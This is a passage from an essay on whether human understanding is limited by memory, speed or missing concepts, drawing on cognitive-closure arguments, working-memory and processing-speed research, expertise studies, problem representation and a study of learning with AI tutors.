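Zador's account is partly about a feeling, and some philosophers have thought that understanding is only a feeling. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction vs. Understanding*, contrasts Carl Hempel, who considered understanding subjective and peripheral to the philosophy of science, with scientists who regard it as central to their work. The orbit experiment favours the scientists, because the model couldn't do something useful without the law, whatever anyone felt. This doesn't mean that scientists have to choose between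 good predictions and understanding. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny any fundamental trade-off between the two in neuroscience, even though the models are hard to understand.

To understand a result, a person might also need to grasp the steps that lead to it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who doesn't know all the parts of it that bear on whether its result is justified. Much science that relies on computers is opaque in this way. A climate scientist may know every equation in a simulation, but can't follow the billions of operations that turn the equations into a forecast. Humphreys calls a process "essentially" opaque to someone who could never know all those parts because of the kind of being they are. Both kinds of opacity depend on who is trying to follow the process, so a simulation that no ordinary person can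 follow might be transparent to a mind with more memory and speed.

Humphreys was defining opacity, and his idea works less well as a complete account of understanding. Searle's man knows every step he takes but still doesn't understand Chinese. A person can also see why long multiplication works without having followed all 64 products in a particular calculation. Knowing the steps matters most when a person doesn't want to take a result on trust.

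### Three people and the four colour theorem

The proof of the four colour theorem is a good test for these accounts, because its outline is short and its details are very long. If some flat maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest one. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. They also used a computer to show that any map containing one of these arrangements can be reduced to a smaller map, and that a four-colouring of the smaller map leads to one of the original. Four colours are enough for the smaller map, because the original was supposed to be the smallest that needed five. So four are enough for the original too, and no flat map can need five.

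Someone who looks up the theorem and finds only that it is true understands nothing about why, on any of the three accounts. Someone who looks up the outline can restate the argument and work out, for example, that it would fail if the list had left out an arrangement. That is a fair amount to understand from one paragraph, even though they have to trust other people and a computer for nearly all of the details.

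A person with a very long life and plenty of paper could go through every arrangement by hand. If he follows the instructions by rote, he is much like Searle's man. If he knows what each check is for, he eventually sees every step for himself, and he can explain any arrangement once he has found the right page. In that case he understands a good deal on Hills's account, but much less on Zador's, because he can't run the whole argument in his head. By the end he is also relying on his notes for arrangements he checked decades ago, which isn't very different from relying on a careful colleague.

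A person with an enlarged mind could hold the whole argument in her head, including all the arrangements, and know every step without trusting her notes. She might also notice similarities between arrangements that people miss when they check them one at a time, and so find the shorter proof that mathematicians still want.

Or she might find no single idea that unites the hundreds of arrangements. Perhaps the theorem is true because each one happens to work out. In that case she would have the full explanation, and she might be less dissatisfied with it than we are because she could take it in all at once. Mathematicians who ask for a better reason may be right that one exists, or they may be asking for an explanation that suits a small working memory. It's hard to know which until someone finds a better proof.

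### Would an enlarged person still be human?

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that giving a person more memory and speed produces a different kind of intelligence. If so, an enlarged person who understood something no one else had been able to understand would show as little about human understanding as a person born with wings would show about human flight.

People do fly, however, in aeroplanes. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, uses this example to argue that we should judge the reach of human knowledge by what people can do with their tools. Clark and Chalmers go further and regard Otto himself as a system that includes his notebook. If they are right, people have been extending themselves since they began to write, and brain implants would extend them in the same way.

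The crane is a better comparison for finding things out than for understanding them, because it lifts the load without making the operator stronger. Enlarging someone's mind is like making the operator stronger, but the objection is about exactly this kind of change to the person.

A more worrying version of the objection is that the enlargement might supply the understanding itself. If a cat's brain were connected to a huge computer running a program that already understands calculus, the combination might understand calculus, but nobody would conclude that cats can. To learn anything about the cat, we would have to add only memory and speed and see what its own mind did with them.

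If surgeons gave someone only extra memory and speed, and the person then understood an explanation they couldn't understand before, they must have been short of memory and speed. Similarly, a patient who recovers after taking only vitamin C must have been short of vitamin C. The conclusion about memory and speed would hold whether or not we still called the person human.

In practice, it may be difficult to add only memory and speed. A person who could hold a thousand items in mind would still have to pick out the few that mattered, and might need a new way of directing attention to do it. Existing aids also supply more than storage. Vlerick argues that they change how people reason, and gives the example of space and time. Immanuel Kant thought people could conceive of these only as absolute and independent of each other, but Einstein used mathematics to think of them differently. Deutsch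 can reply that people invented the mathematics with the minds they already had, but more storage alone would not have given Kant the theory of relativity.

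## Could something other than memory and speed be missing?

Some philosophers and scientists suspect that there are concepts no human could ever acquire, unlike the concepts of relativity, which Kant lacked but physicists acquired about a century after his death. If such concepts exist, some explanations would remain incomprehensible to people however much memory and speed they had.

### Rats and prime numbers

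The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Vlerick points out that before the discovery of DNA's structure, heredity was an unsolved problem rather than a mystery.

What counts as a mystery depends on the species. *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* gives the example of a rat, which can learn to run complicated mazes but can never be trained to turn right at every prime number, because it doesn't have the concept of a prime and can't be given one. Chomsky sees no reason why people wouldn't have similar limits.

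In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) calls the existence of human mysteries a truism of biology. The genes that enable an embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. He expects that whatever equips the mind to do physics also prevents it from thinking in some other ways.

He also replies to Deutsch, who holds that people can go on finding better explanations forever. Perhaps they can, but an endless series can still leave things out. "English is infinite, but doesn't include Greek", and the even numbers go on forever without including seven. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from endless progress that people could explain everything.

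But Deutsch has a separate argument, based on the universal computer, that Chomsky doesn't answer. A laptop has a fixed structure too, and will never grow wings, but with enough memory it can run any program. So a mind could have a definite structure without having a limited range. A person with written rules could also run any maze, even one whose point only aliens knew, but might still not understand why the rules worked, and that could remain a mystery to humans.

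### McGinn on the mind and the brain

Chomsky doesn't claim to know exactly which questions are mysteries, but Colin McGinn thinks the mind-body problem is one. *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* traces cognitive closure, the inability of a certain kind of mind to grasp certain truths, to how that mind forms concepts. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. This mind could notice that a gas in a sealed container exerts more pressure when it gets hotter, and could wonder why. It could never find out, because the explanation involves molecules, which it can't perceive. Gases would always seem mysterious to it, even though their behavior has an ordinary explanation.

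McGinn thinks that people are in the same position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains why it is conscious, since the alternative is a miracle.
2. People could look for this property either by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience tells us what pain is like, but not how it depends on the brain.
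4. Looking at a brain shows us things arranged in space, and no arrangement in space seems able to explain a feeling.
5. Reasoning from what we see in the brain doesn't help either, because we would only introduce the concepts we needed to explain what we saw.
6. So people can't form a concept of the property.

To explain the fifth step, McGinn says that people arrived at the concept of a molecule by thinking of very small versions of objects they could see. But a very small version of something in the brain would explain pain no better than the original. And scientists who are only trying to explain physical events in the brain can do so with other physical events, so they will never need to mention consciousness or whatever produces it.

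McGinn also argues that a complete theory would have to cover bats, which find their way by echoes. To understand that part, we would need to know what a bat's experience is like, and he thinks we can't.

McGinn thinks more memory and speed would not help. Even if our descendants had enormous frontal lobes, they would still be stumped as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He says the problem defeats us because of its type, not its size. He suspects that the explanation is fairly simple, because consciousness evolved long before language. In *Is the Problem of Consciousness Hard?*, he compares consciousness to checkers and language to chess, and suggests that people happen to be better at understanding the more complicated of the two. He still holds this view, according to Kuhn's summary, *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, which McGinn checked in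 June 2026.

If the explanation of consciousness is short, a lack of memory can't be why people fail to understand it. But the early origin of consciousness is weak evidence that its explanation is short. Photosynthesis, for example, is older than any animal, yet its chemistry is very intricate.

The fifth step is also open to doubt. Besides making physical observations, scientists can ask people what they feel and look for something that would explain why certain feelings go with certain kinds of brain activity. McGinn would reply that neither physical concepts nor concepts of experience could explain this connection. But people might form a concept of another kind. McGinn says that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection, and he suggests that a mind which formed all its concepts this way might solve the problem easily. Since people can already do mathematics,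 he needs a reason why they couldn't use it here.

### The fast dog

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge separates speed from other abilities more simply. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asks us to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours. He adds that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind first.

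Vinge uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours but faster. To show how formidable even this would be, he imagines being held prisoner by captors who think a million times more slowly than he does, and expects that he could soon persuade them to do something that would set him free. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he finds it hard to say what.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, and a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

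Vinge's test is a little unfair to the dog because it adds speed but no memory. A dog thinking a million times faster than normal would also have very little to learn from, since a ball in the air for two seconds would seem to take 23 days to land. Still, it's hard to believe that a dog with a perfect memory, in a world sped up to match, would ever discover prime numbers.

Deutsch can agree with all of this, since he thinks that chimpanzees, and presumably dogs, lack the right program. But it would beg the question to say that some better mind could surpass people as people surpass dogs, because Deutsch claims that people have crossed a line that dogs haven't. Rees's argument from chimpanzees has the same weakness. The dog's failure doesn't show that there is only one such line, either.

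### Truths nobody can imagine

People can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert asks what people could ever discover about things they can't conceive of at all.

He thinks there are such things partly because brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection should have given people no more intelligence than they needed to survive on the savannah. If a complete science requires an ability that didn't help people survive there, and that wasn't a side effect of one that did, people probably don't have it.

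Wolpert also offers a statistical argument. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and all of them lacked the abilities needed to understand the physical world fully. By a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has happened in all of n cases, the probability that it will happen in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species, the probability that people also lack some needed ability is about 0.999999999.

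Wolpert admits that this argument is crude. The same reasoning would show that people almost certainly can't do algebra, since no other species can. We know that people are very unusual in the abilities that matter here, so we can't treat them as just another species.

Wolpert himself raises a difficulty for the argument from evolution, which is that people have nevertheless worked out the Standard Model of particle physics. He wonders whether this ability is an accidental by-product of some other trait. If so, what our ancestors needed is a poor guide to how far the ability extends.

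### Having a theory without finding it intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, think that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory with having one but being unable to grasp it intuitively. People can also grasp a false theory, as astronomers did when they believed that the sun went round the Earth. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence for cognitive closure is mainly bewilderment. He writes that the head spins when we think about mind and matter, but quantum theory also makes heads spin, and physicists have that theory anyway.

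This is a good objection to any argument that relies on bewilderment. It's weaker against the six steps above, which are about whether people could form the necessary concept. Vlerick and Boudry accept that they haven't ruled out that some things are closed to us.

Boudry and colleagues use the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, to illustrate the difference between having a theory and picturing what it describes. Nobody can picture a tesseract the way we picture a cube, but it's easy to work out how many edges it has. A cube has 8 corners, 3 edges meet at each corner, and every edge joins 2 corners, so there are 8 × 3 ÷ 2 = 12 edges. A tesseract has 16 corners with 4 edges meeting at each, so it has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

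Someone who follows this can work out the answer for five dimensions, 32 × 5 ÷ 2 = 80. So they understand it by the ability test, even though they have no mental picture of it.

### How physicists learned to think about quantum theory

Boudry and colleagues use quantum theory to show how aids can help people understand ideas that don't come naturally to them. Instruments help by turning things we can't perceive, such as X-rays, into things we can, such as images on film.

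Mathematics then lets physicists reason about things they can't picture. In ordinary life, if something can happen in two ways that exclude each other, we add the two probabilities. In quantum theory, physicists give each way a number called an amplitude, add the amplitudes, and square the size of the total to get the probability. Suppose a particle of light can reach a detector by two paths, each with an amplitude of ½. If someone blocks one path, the particle arrives with a probability of (½)² = ¼. With both paths open, the amplitudes can have the same sign or opposite signs, depending on the lengths of the paths. If the signs are opposite, the probability is (½ − ½)² = 0, so opening the second path stops the particle from arriving. If the signs are the same, the probability is (½ + ½)² = 1, and the particle always arrives. Adding the probabilities for the two paths would give ¼ + ¼ = ½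 in either case.

Metaphors make this easier to think about. When two sets of ripples meet on a pond, the water stays level wherever the crests of one set meet the troughs of the other, and amplitudes cancel in much the same way. Every metaphor eventually fails, and this one does because a detector never finds half a particle of light.

People can also build one metaphor on another. Isaac Newton explained the solar system, which had once been hard to make sense of, by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system, with electrons in place of planets. Physics students still learn Rutherford's model and where it goes wrong, then do the same with Niels Bohr's improved version. According to Boudry and colleagues, experts eventually develop real intuitions and can often tell that a result is wrong before doing the full calculation.

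Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and noted that people had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. The aliens might have concluded that people would never understand curved space or quantum theory. They would have been wrong, and people came to understand both without a new kind of brain. So we should be cautious about inferring what people can never understand from what they find natural. But these and other successes can't show that human understanding has no limit.

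Chomsky, by contrast, thinks physicists gave up on an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories. Galileo and his contemporaries wanted to understand the world as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton considered absurd, but physicists kept the theory because it worked. Chomsky could say they did the same with quantum theory.

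This seems too pessimistic about gravity. In Einstein's theory, matter curves the space and time around it, and changes in the curvature spread no faster than light, so nothing has to act instantly across a distance. That removed the part of Newton's theory he disliked most, more than two centuries after he published it. The world still isn't the kind of machine Galileo wanted, but perhaps people were wrong to expect one.

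### A wall or a swamp?

Boudry and colleagues think a limit on understanding is more likely to resemble a swamp than the wall people tend to imagine. Each advance would take more effort than the last, but progress would never have to stop.

More memory and speed would help if each advance were merely harder than the last, though perhaps not very much. If every advance took twice as much work as the one before, a civilisation that could do a thousand times as much work would make only about ten more advances. McGinn's argument requires a limit that no amount of extra work could overcome.

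Boudry and colleagues think that, for anything McGinn calls a mystery, it's up to him to show that no combination of aids, including ones nobody has invented yet, would bring people closer to a solution. They add that he would have to know a lot about consciousness to be sure that people can't understand it. This last point is weaker than it looks, because people can know that they are missing something without knowing what it is. A woman blind from birth, for example, knows that other people can see colours.

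It's also hard to see how anyone could meet their demand. Mathematicians have proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. They could prove this because they know exactly what those two tools can do, but nobody knows exactly what future aids will do. So McGinn's failure to meet the demand is only weak evidence that there is no limit to human understanding. Boudry and colleagues conclude only that it's too early to be pessimistic, which is reasonable but a much weaker claim than Deutsch's, that people can understand everything that can be understood.

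### Can people always build the concept they need?

Boudry and colleagues stress that people can combine aids in endlessly many ways, but endlessly many combinations can still leave something out. For example, a mind that could join statements only with "and" and "or" could make ever longer combinations, but none of them would mean "not". Any such combination is true when all its parts are true, whereas "not" turns a true statement into a false one. More memory wouldn't help this mind, but adding the single concept "not" would let it express every possible way in which the truth of a whole statement depends on the truth of its parts.

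So a limit can be one of kind rather than amount, and a small addition can sometimes remove it completely. Nobody knows whether human concepts are like the set without "not" or like the complete set. Deutsch in effect thinks people already have the complete set.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that people can form new concepts only by combining ones they already have, and that the basic ones are innate. He saw no guarantee that the concepts needed for true science were among the possible combinations. Vlerick finds this view of concepts implausible, since it implies that Aristotle was born with the ingredients for concepts like "proton" and "computer". He also discusses the philosopher Matthew Rellihan's example of a colour-blind man who learns which things are red because his wife points them out. A chemist similarly relies on litmus paper to find out which liquids are acids.

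The man can now talk correctly about red things, but he doesn't understand much about red. He would understand more if he learned how surfaces reflect light of different wavelengths. Then he could use an instrument to identify red things his wife had never seen, and predict how they would look to her under a blue lamp. He still wouldn't know what it is like to see red. McGinn points out that this has nothing to do with complexity, since the experience itself is simple, so a larger memory wouldn't help.

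There are probably some concepts that people can't build from the ones they have, but it's less clear that any explanation requires them. A physicist who has never seen colours can understand why the sky is blue. The most likely exception is an explanation of experience, so McGinn's example is a better candidate for a human limit than anything in physics. But people might be able to understand how brains produce experiences without having all of those experiences themselves.

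### Telling a missing concept from a shortage

Chomsky says that experiments could help to find the boundary between problems and mysteries, but he doesn't describe one that would do it. One approach would be to give people the smallest possible version of a problem. People who can't multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads can usually multiply one-digit numbers, which suggests that they are short of memory. If they had no concept of multiplication, they would fail with small numbers too.

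Experimenters would have to use new cases, because memory can hide a missing concept. A rat might memorise a maze where it has to turn right at the prime-numbered junctions: the second, third, fifth and seventh. If it then went wrong at the eleventh and thirteenth, the experimenters would know that it hadn't learned the rule.

By this test, people seem to lack a concept when they think about consciousness. Nobody can explain how even the simplest animal has the simplest feeling. But nobody could once explain how the simplest organism passed on its traits, and people later acquired the concepts they needed. So the test can show that a concept is missing now, but not that people will never acquire it.

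Experimenters could also give people more time, more paper or a version of the explanation in shorter parts. This help should reduce their mistakes on new cases if they are short only of memory and speed, but it should make little difference if they lack a concept, unless it happens to lead them to the concept.

To show that people could never acquire a concept, it would help to have a teacher who already had it. People can be that teacher for rats. Ours would have to be an alien or a machine that could reliably answer questions no human could. If it spent years trying to teach able and willing people, and they still failed on the smallest new cases with every aid available, that would be good evidence that something other than memory and speed was missing. But the teacher might be bad at teaching, so the experimenters would also want to see it succeed with a pupil that wasn't human.

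## How tight are human limits, and how far do aids lift them?

Knowing how much memory and speed people have helps us tell whether they can't understand an explanation because they lack a concept or because they lack memory or speed. Psychologists have been measuring both limits since the 1950s, and they estimate that a person can hold about four separate items in mind and makes choices at roughly ten bits a second. These numbers are smaller than most people expect, but with practice, or when the same material is better arranged, people can do far more than you would predict from them.

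### Seven digits or four chunks

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes experiments in which people heard a list at one item a second and then tried to repeat it. They usually managed about seven items. Miller wanted to know what this was a limit on, and the results don't fit a fixed limit on information. Psychologists had begun to measure information in bits, where one bit is what it takes to decide between two equally likely alternatives. A binary digit carries one bit, a decimal digit about 3.3, and a word picked at random from a list of a thousand about ten. If memory held a fixed number of bits, someone who could repeat seven decimal digits, or about 23 bits, should have managed 23 binary digits but only two or three words. People repeated about nine binary digits and about five words.

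The five words contain more than five times as much information as the nine digits. So the limit seems to be mainly on the number of chunks, and people can remember more by putting more into each one.

The psychologist Sidney Smith tried recoding binary digits to make them easier to remember. In one of his schemes, each group of three digits is replaced by a single digit from 0 to 7: 000 becomes 0, 001 becomes 1, and so on. The eighteen digits 101000100111001110 become 504716, which most people can remember. Smith taught schemes like this to twenty people in five or ten minutes. Their memory improved, but less than he had expected, apparently because they lost part of the next group while still translating the last one. After drilling himself until the translation was almost automatic, Smith could repeat about forty binary digits.

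Miller did not attach much importance to the number seven. People can also identify only about six different pitches without confusing them, but he thought that was a different kind of limit. He suspected that the recurrence of seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Later psychologists argued that seven was too high, because people silently rehearse a list and group the items as they hear it. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, gives the example of the letters "fbicbsibmirs". Twelve letters are too many for most people, but anyone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four groups, or chunks, to remember. To prevent grouping and rehearsal, experimenters present more unrelated items than people can group in the time available, or make people say a single word over and over so that they can't rehearse. Under these conditions people remember three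 to five chunks, about four on average. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, a later review, Cowan gives the same range for young adults.

Psychologists agree that people can keep only a handful of unfamiliar, unconnected items ready for use, but they disagree about whether there is one fixed limit. Some think that memories fade with time rather than fill a fixed number of slots, and others think that each kind of material has its own limit.

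### How many things can people relate at once?

Remembering four items is easier than understanding how they affect one another. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this understanding with bar graphs of made-up data about everyday things such as cakes. Each graph showed an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones by two points if the cakes are chocolate and by five points if they are carrot. That is a two-way interaction of three points. If the three points shrink to one when the cakes have icing, there is also a three-way interaction. Each new variable doubles the number of bars, from four for two variables to sixteen for four.

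The participants were thirty academics and graduate students experienced in reading such data. They had to choose the wording that correctly described each graph. A graph with more variables contains more to read, so the experimenters compared each three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that together had the same number of bars and about as much text. Any extra difficulty would then come from having to consider three variables together.

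Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence fell too, according to a University of Queensland press release (2005), and workers facing such a problem may switch to a simplified version of it that doesn't take everything into account.

People do seem to simplify in this way. In a German experiment from the early 1980s, 48 people each spent 120 simulated months as mayor of a small town, where they could set taxes and influence the main employer, a clock factory. They tended to trace everything back to one variable that looked central, and they neglected side effects. This gave them the impression that they had the town under control.

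Four variables is a tight limit, and Halford's participants were not beginners. But the experimenters deliberately chose problems that were hard to break into parts, and they didn't test how well the same people could do after months of practice on five-way interactions.

Chunks can also help with relations, but they hide the relations among their own parts. A driver can treat her speed as one quantity and relate it to three others, such as the weight of the car, the state of the road and the distance to the car in front. While she does this, she can't see how her speed depends on the length of the journey and the time it takes. To see that, she has to take the chunk apart, and it then needs more than one place.

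### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate how fast people act and decide. For a given task, they work out how many different outcomes a person could have produced and calculate how many bits it takes to select one. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist's rate at about ten bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

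The typist's fingers don't seem to be the main obstacle, because people are also slow at taking in information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One champion needed only about 5.5 seconds to study the cube. It can be in any of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or just under twelve bits a second. The record holder at memorising binary digits learned 1,467 in five minutes, or about five bits a second. The best rate for memorising a shuffled pack of cards was about eighteen bits a second.

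Ten bits a second is therefore only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's own estimates include 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. But even fifty is tiny compared with the billion or so bits a second that the senses collect.

At ten bits a second for sixteen hours a day, a person would take in about two gigabytes in eighty years. If an explanation were still longer than that with everything repetitive or predictable removed, no unaided person could live long enough to read it. At fifty bits a second the limit would be about ten gigabytes, so the exact rate doesn't change the conclusion much.

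In an interview with Zimmer (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and working through an unfamiliar explanation is presumably one of them.

A more important objection for explanations is that the figure of ten bits a second counts only the choices a person makes and leaves out most of what goes into each one. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a few words can call up a large body of knowledge that speaker and listener already share. Telling a mathematician that a proof "works by induction" takes very few bits, but it brings to mind a whole method and the usual ways it goes wrong. Jiang adds that people might also have a faster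 internal stream of plans or meanings that behavioural experiments don't detect. The figure may reflect how fast people take in new information more than how much thinking each piece sets off.

This matters for anyone who hopes to think faster by connecting their brain to a computer. Scientific American reports that Elon Musk wants such a connection because speaking and writing are so slow, and suggests he would probably be disappointed. Jiang expects that more electrodes would reduce errors and save people the effort of moving, but people would still have to form each intention and confirm that it was what they meant. The connection would be a better external aid, but it would not enlarge the mind unless people also formed their intentions more quickly.

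### When early results fade

Slowness can make people's thinking worse as well as delay it. Salthouse (1996), in *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition*, describes two ways this can happen, to explain why older adults do less well than younger ones on tests of memory and reasoning. Sometimes people spend so long on the early steps that they have no time left for the later ones. Sometimes the early results have faded, or other thoughts have displaced them, by the time the later results are ready. Salthouse says this second problem arises however much time a person has.

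Suppose a problem has five intermediate results, each takes ten seconds to work out, and people forget each one after thirty seconds. When a person finishes the fifth, forty seconds have passed since they finished the first, and they have forgotten it. They can work it out again, but that takes another ten seconds, and by then they have forgotten the third, so they never have all five in mind at once. Someone who thought twice as fast would finish after twenty-five seconds with all five results still in mind.

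Writing the results down solves this problem, because the first result is still on the page forty seconds later. But the work still takes at least fifty seconds, so paper doesn't help someone who has only forty. Nor does it help with an explanation that takes longer than a lifetime to work through. A computer can help with that, as long as the person doesn't need to go through every step.

A person who has written all five results on paper still has to reread them to bring them back to mind. If each takes a second to reread, none will have faded by the time they reach the last, but a person with room for only four will have to drop one to make room for the fifth.

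Salthouse's theory has some support. When researchers adjust statistically for speed, much of the difference in working memory between younger and older adults disappears, although this doesn't prove that slowness causes the difference. In computer models of thinking, lower speed usually makes many kinds of performance gradually worse and seldom destroys any completely. So the contributor who, after a stroke, found that their working memory failed suddenly at two levels of indirection was probably short of places in working memory rather than speed.

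### Practice

In 1978 a young man known as SF began to practise repeating lists of digits. Experimenters read him one digit a second, making the next list one digit longer after a correct answer and shorter after a mistake. At first he could repeat seven digits, like most people. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that he reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reports that he later reached 82. A second man, who learned SF's method, reached 68. The longest spans published before this were around twenty digits.

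SF was a long-distance runner, and he remembered many groups of digits as running times. He could think of 3584 as three minutes and 58.4 seconds, a very good mile time. He also learned a fixed arrangement of groups within larger groups, which he used to remember where each group belonged in the list. With practice he became faster at both. But when the experimenters gave him consonants instead of digits, he could remember only about six.

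So SF had learned to store digits quickly in long-term memory and find them again, while his working memory had not grown. In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts in many fields use long-term memory this way, keeping only a few cues in mind and using them to retrieve the rest. *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world-class memorist* (2017) gives a similar account of a champion who could memorise digits much faster than one a second.

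*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* concludes that with a suitable method "there is seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". This may be true of how much a person can store, but SF still took in only one digit, or 3.3 bits, a second, a lower rate than for most of the tasks in Zheng and Meister's table.

Chess masters have a more useful version of the same ability. After looking at a position from a game for five or ten seconds, they can put nearly every piece back in its place, while beginners can place only three or four. When the pieces are placed at random, masters remember them as badly as beginners do. Similarly, experienced programmers remember many more lines of a working program than novices do, but their experience hardly helps when the lines are scrambled. In one study, the most experienced programmers remembered eighteen lines of a real program but only six of a scrambled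 one.

SF's running times helped him remember digits but had nothing to do with what the digits meant. Chess patterns are about the game, and a master who recognises one often knows what to do next. Chase and Ericsson describe a study of people who spent five weeks learning gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Some simple patterns let a player force a win, in one case over a sequence of eleven moves starting from just four stones. The players worked through the moves one at a time at first, but later they looked for the patterns instead.

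People seem to understand long arguments mainly by working through a chain of steps until they can recognise the whole chain as one thing, then using it as a single step in a longer argument. Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, say that acquired skills can get round basic limits on working memory and sequential processing. A gomoku player who remembers that a pattern wins, but not why, can find out again by playing through the moves.

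What people see in the same material also depends on what they have learned to look for. In another experiment, people who had learned both gomoku and go, which use the same board and stones, saw one arrangement twice, rotated and with the colours swapped between viewings so that nobody would notice. People who thought it came from a game of go remembered about twice as many of the patterns that matter in go, while people who thought it came from gomoku remembered more of the patterns that matter in gomoku.

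Practice takes hundreds or thousands of hours, and it helps very little with anything that doesn't contain the patterns a person has learned. Someone who meets an explanation in a completely new subject is like the chess master looking at scattered pieces.

### The same puzzle in a better form

People can sometimes save themselves most of this effort by changing how they write a problem down. In one game, two players take turns to choose a number from 1 to 9, and neither may choose a number that has already gone. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. It is quite hard to play in one's head. But we can write the numbers like this:

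2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8

Every row, column and diagonal of the square adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. If one player has 2 and 6, anyone can see that the other must take 7 to block. The square lets the players see what they would otherwise have to calculate and remember, without giving them any more memory.

Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman tested this kind of difference in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (1994). People had to solve a puzzle by moving three objects of different sizes between three places. They could move only one object at a time, take only the largest object from a place, and put it only where it would be the largest. In one version the objects were oranges on plates, and people had to remember all three rules. In another they were doughnuts on pegs with the largest on top, so nobody could take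 the wrong one. In a third they were full cups of coffee in stacks, and putting a smaller cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee. People found the oranges hardest and the coffee easiest, although the three puzzles had the same solution.

A better form can save memory, and it can also remove the need for a long search. Cutting two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? Trying every arrangement by hand would take far too long, and people who try a few usually can't tell whether they have just been unlucky. But every domino covers one black square and one white square, and the two missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

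Someone who saw only the search might have thought the explanation was too long for a person to understand, when it takes only two sentences. The colours were already on the board, but somebody had to think of counting them, and neither more paper nor a faster brain guarantees that anyone will.

### Dividing a problem into parts

Another approach is to keep the problem as it is and deal with it one part at a time. John Duncan and colleagues (2017), in *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*, studied this with the picture puzzles found in intelligence tests, in which people work out a missing picture from how the others change. They simplified the puzzles so that each change was trivial on its own and people had very little to remember, and they removed time pressure. People who scored low on ordinary intelligence tests still did badly. But when the researchers laid out the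 puzzles so that the separate parts were easier to see, the same people did far better.

Duncan and colleagues conclude that people who struggle with such puzzles have trouble splitting a complicated whole into simple parts that they can attend to separately. This fits Deutsch's view in one respect, since people who seemed unable to solve a problem could solve it when someone presented it differently. But more memory would probably not have been enough, because the puzzles hardly needed any. The experimenters split the puzzles into parts for the participants, and to do that they had to understand the puzzles already.

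Dividing a puzzle works well when its parts are mostly independent. If the shape of the missing picture depends on one thing and its colour on another, a person can work out each separately and combine the answers. Halford's cake problems are much harder to divide because the effect of icing depends on everything else. Dividing a long argument among several people raises further difficulties, because each person sees only part of it.

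### Learning with an AI assistant

AI assistants can divide up a problem, find a better notation for it or just solve it. Whether people understand more seems to depend on which of these they ask for.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answers, and a third had no AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' grades by 48 per cent and the version with hints raised them by 127 per cent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the group that never had AI, while those who had received hints did about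 as well as that group.

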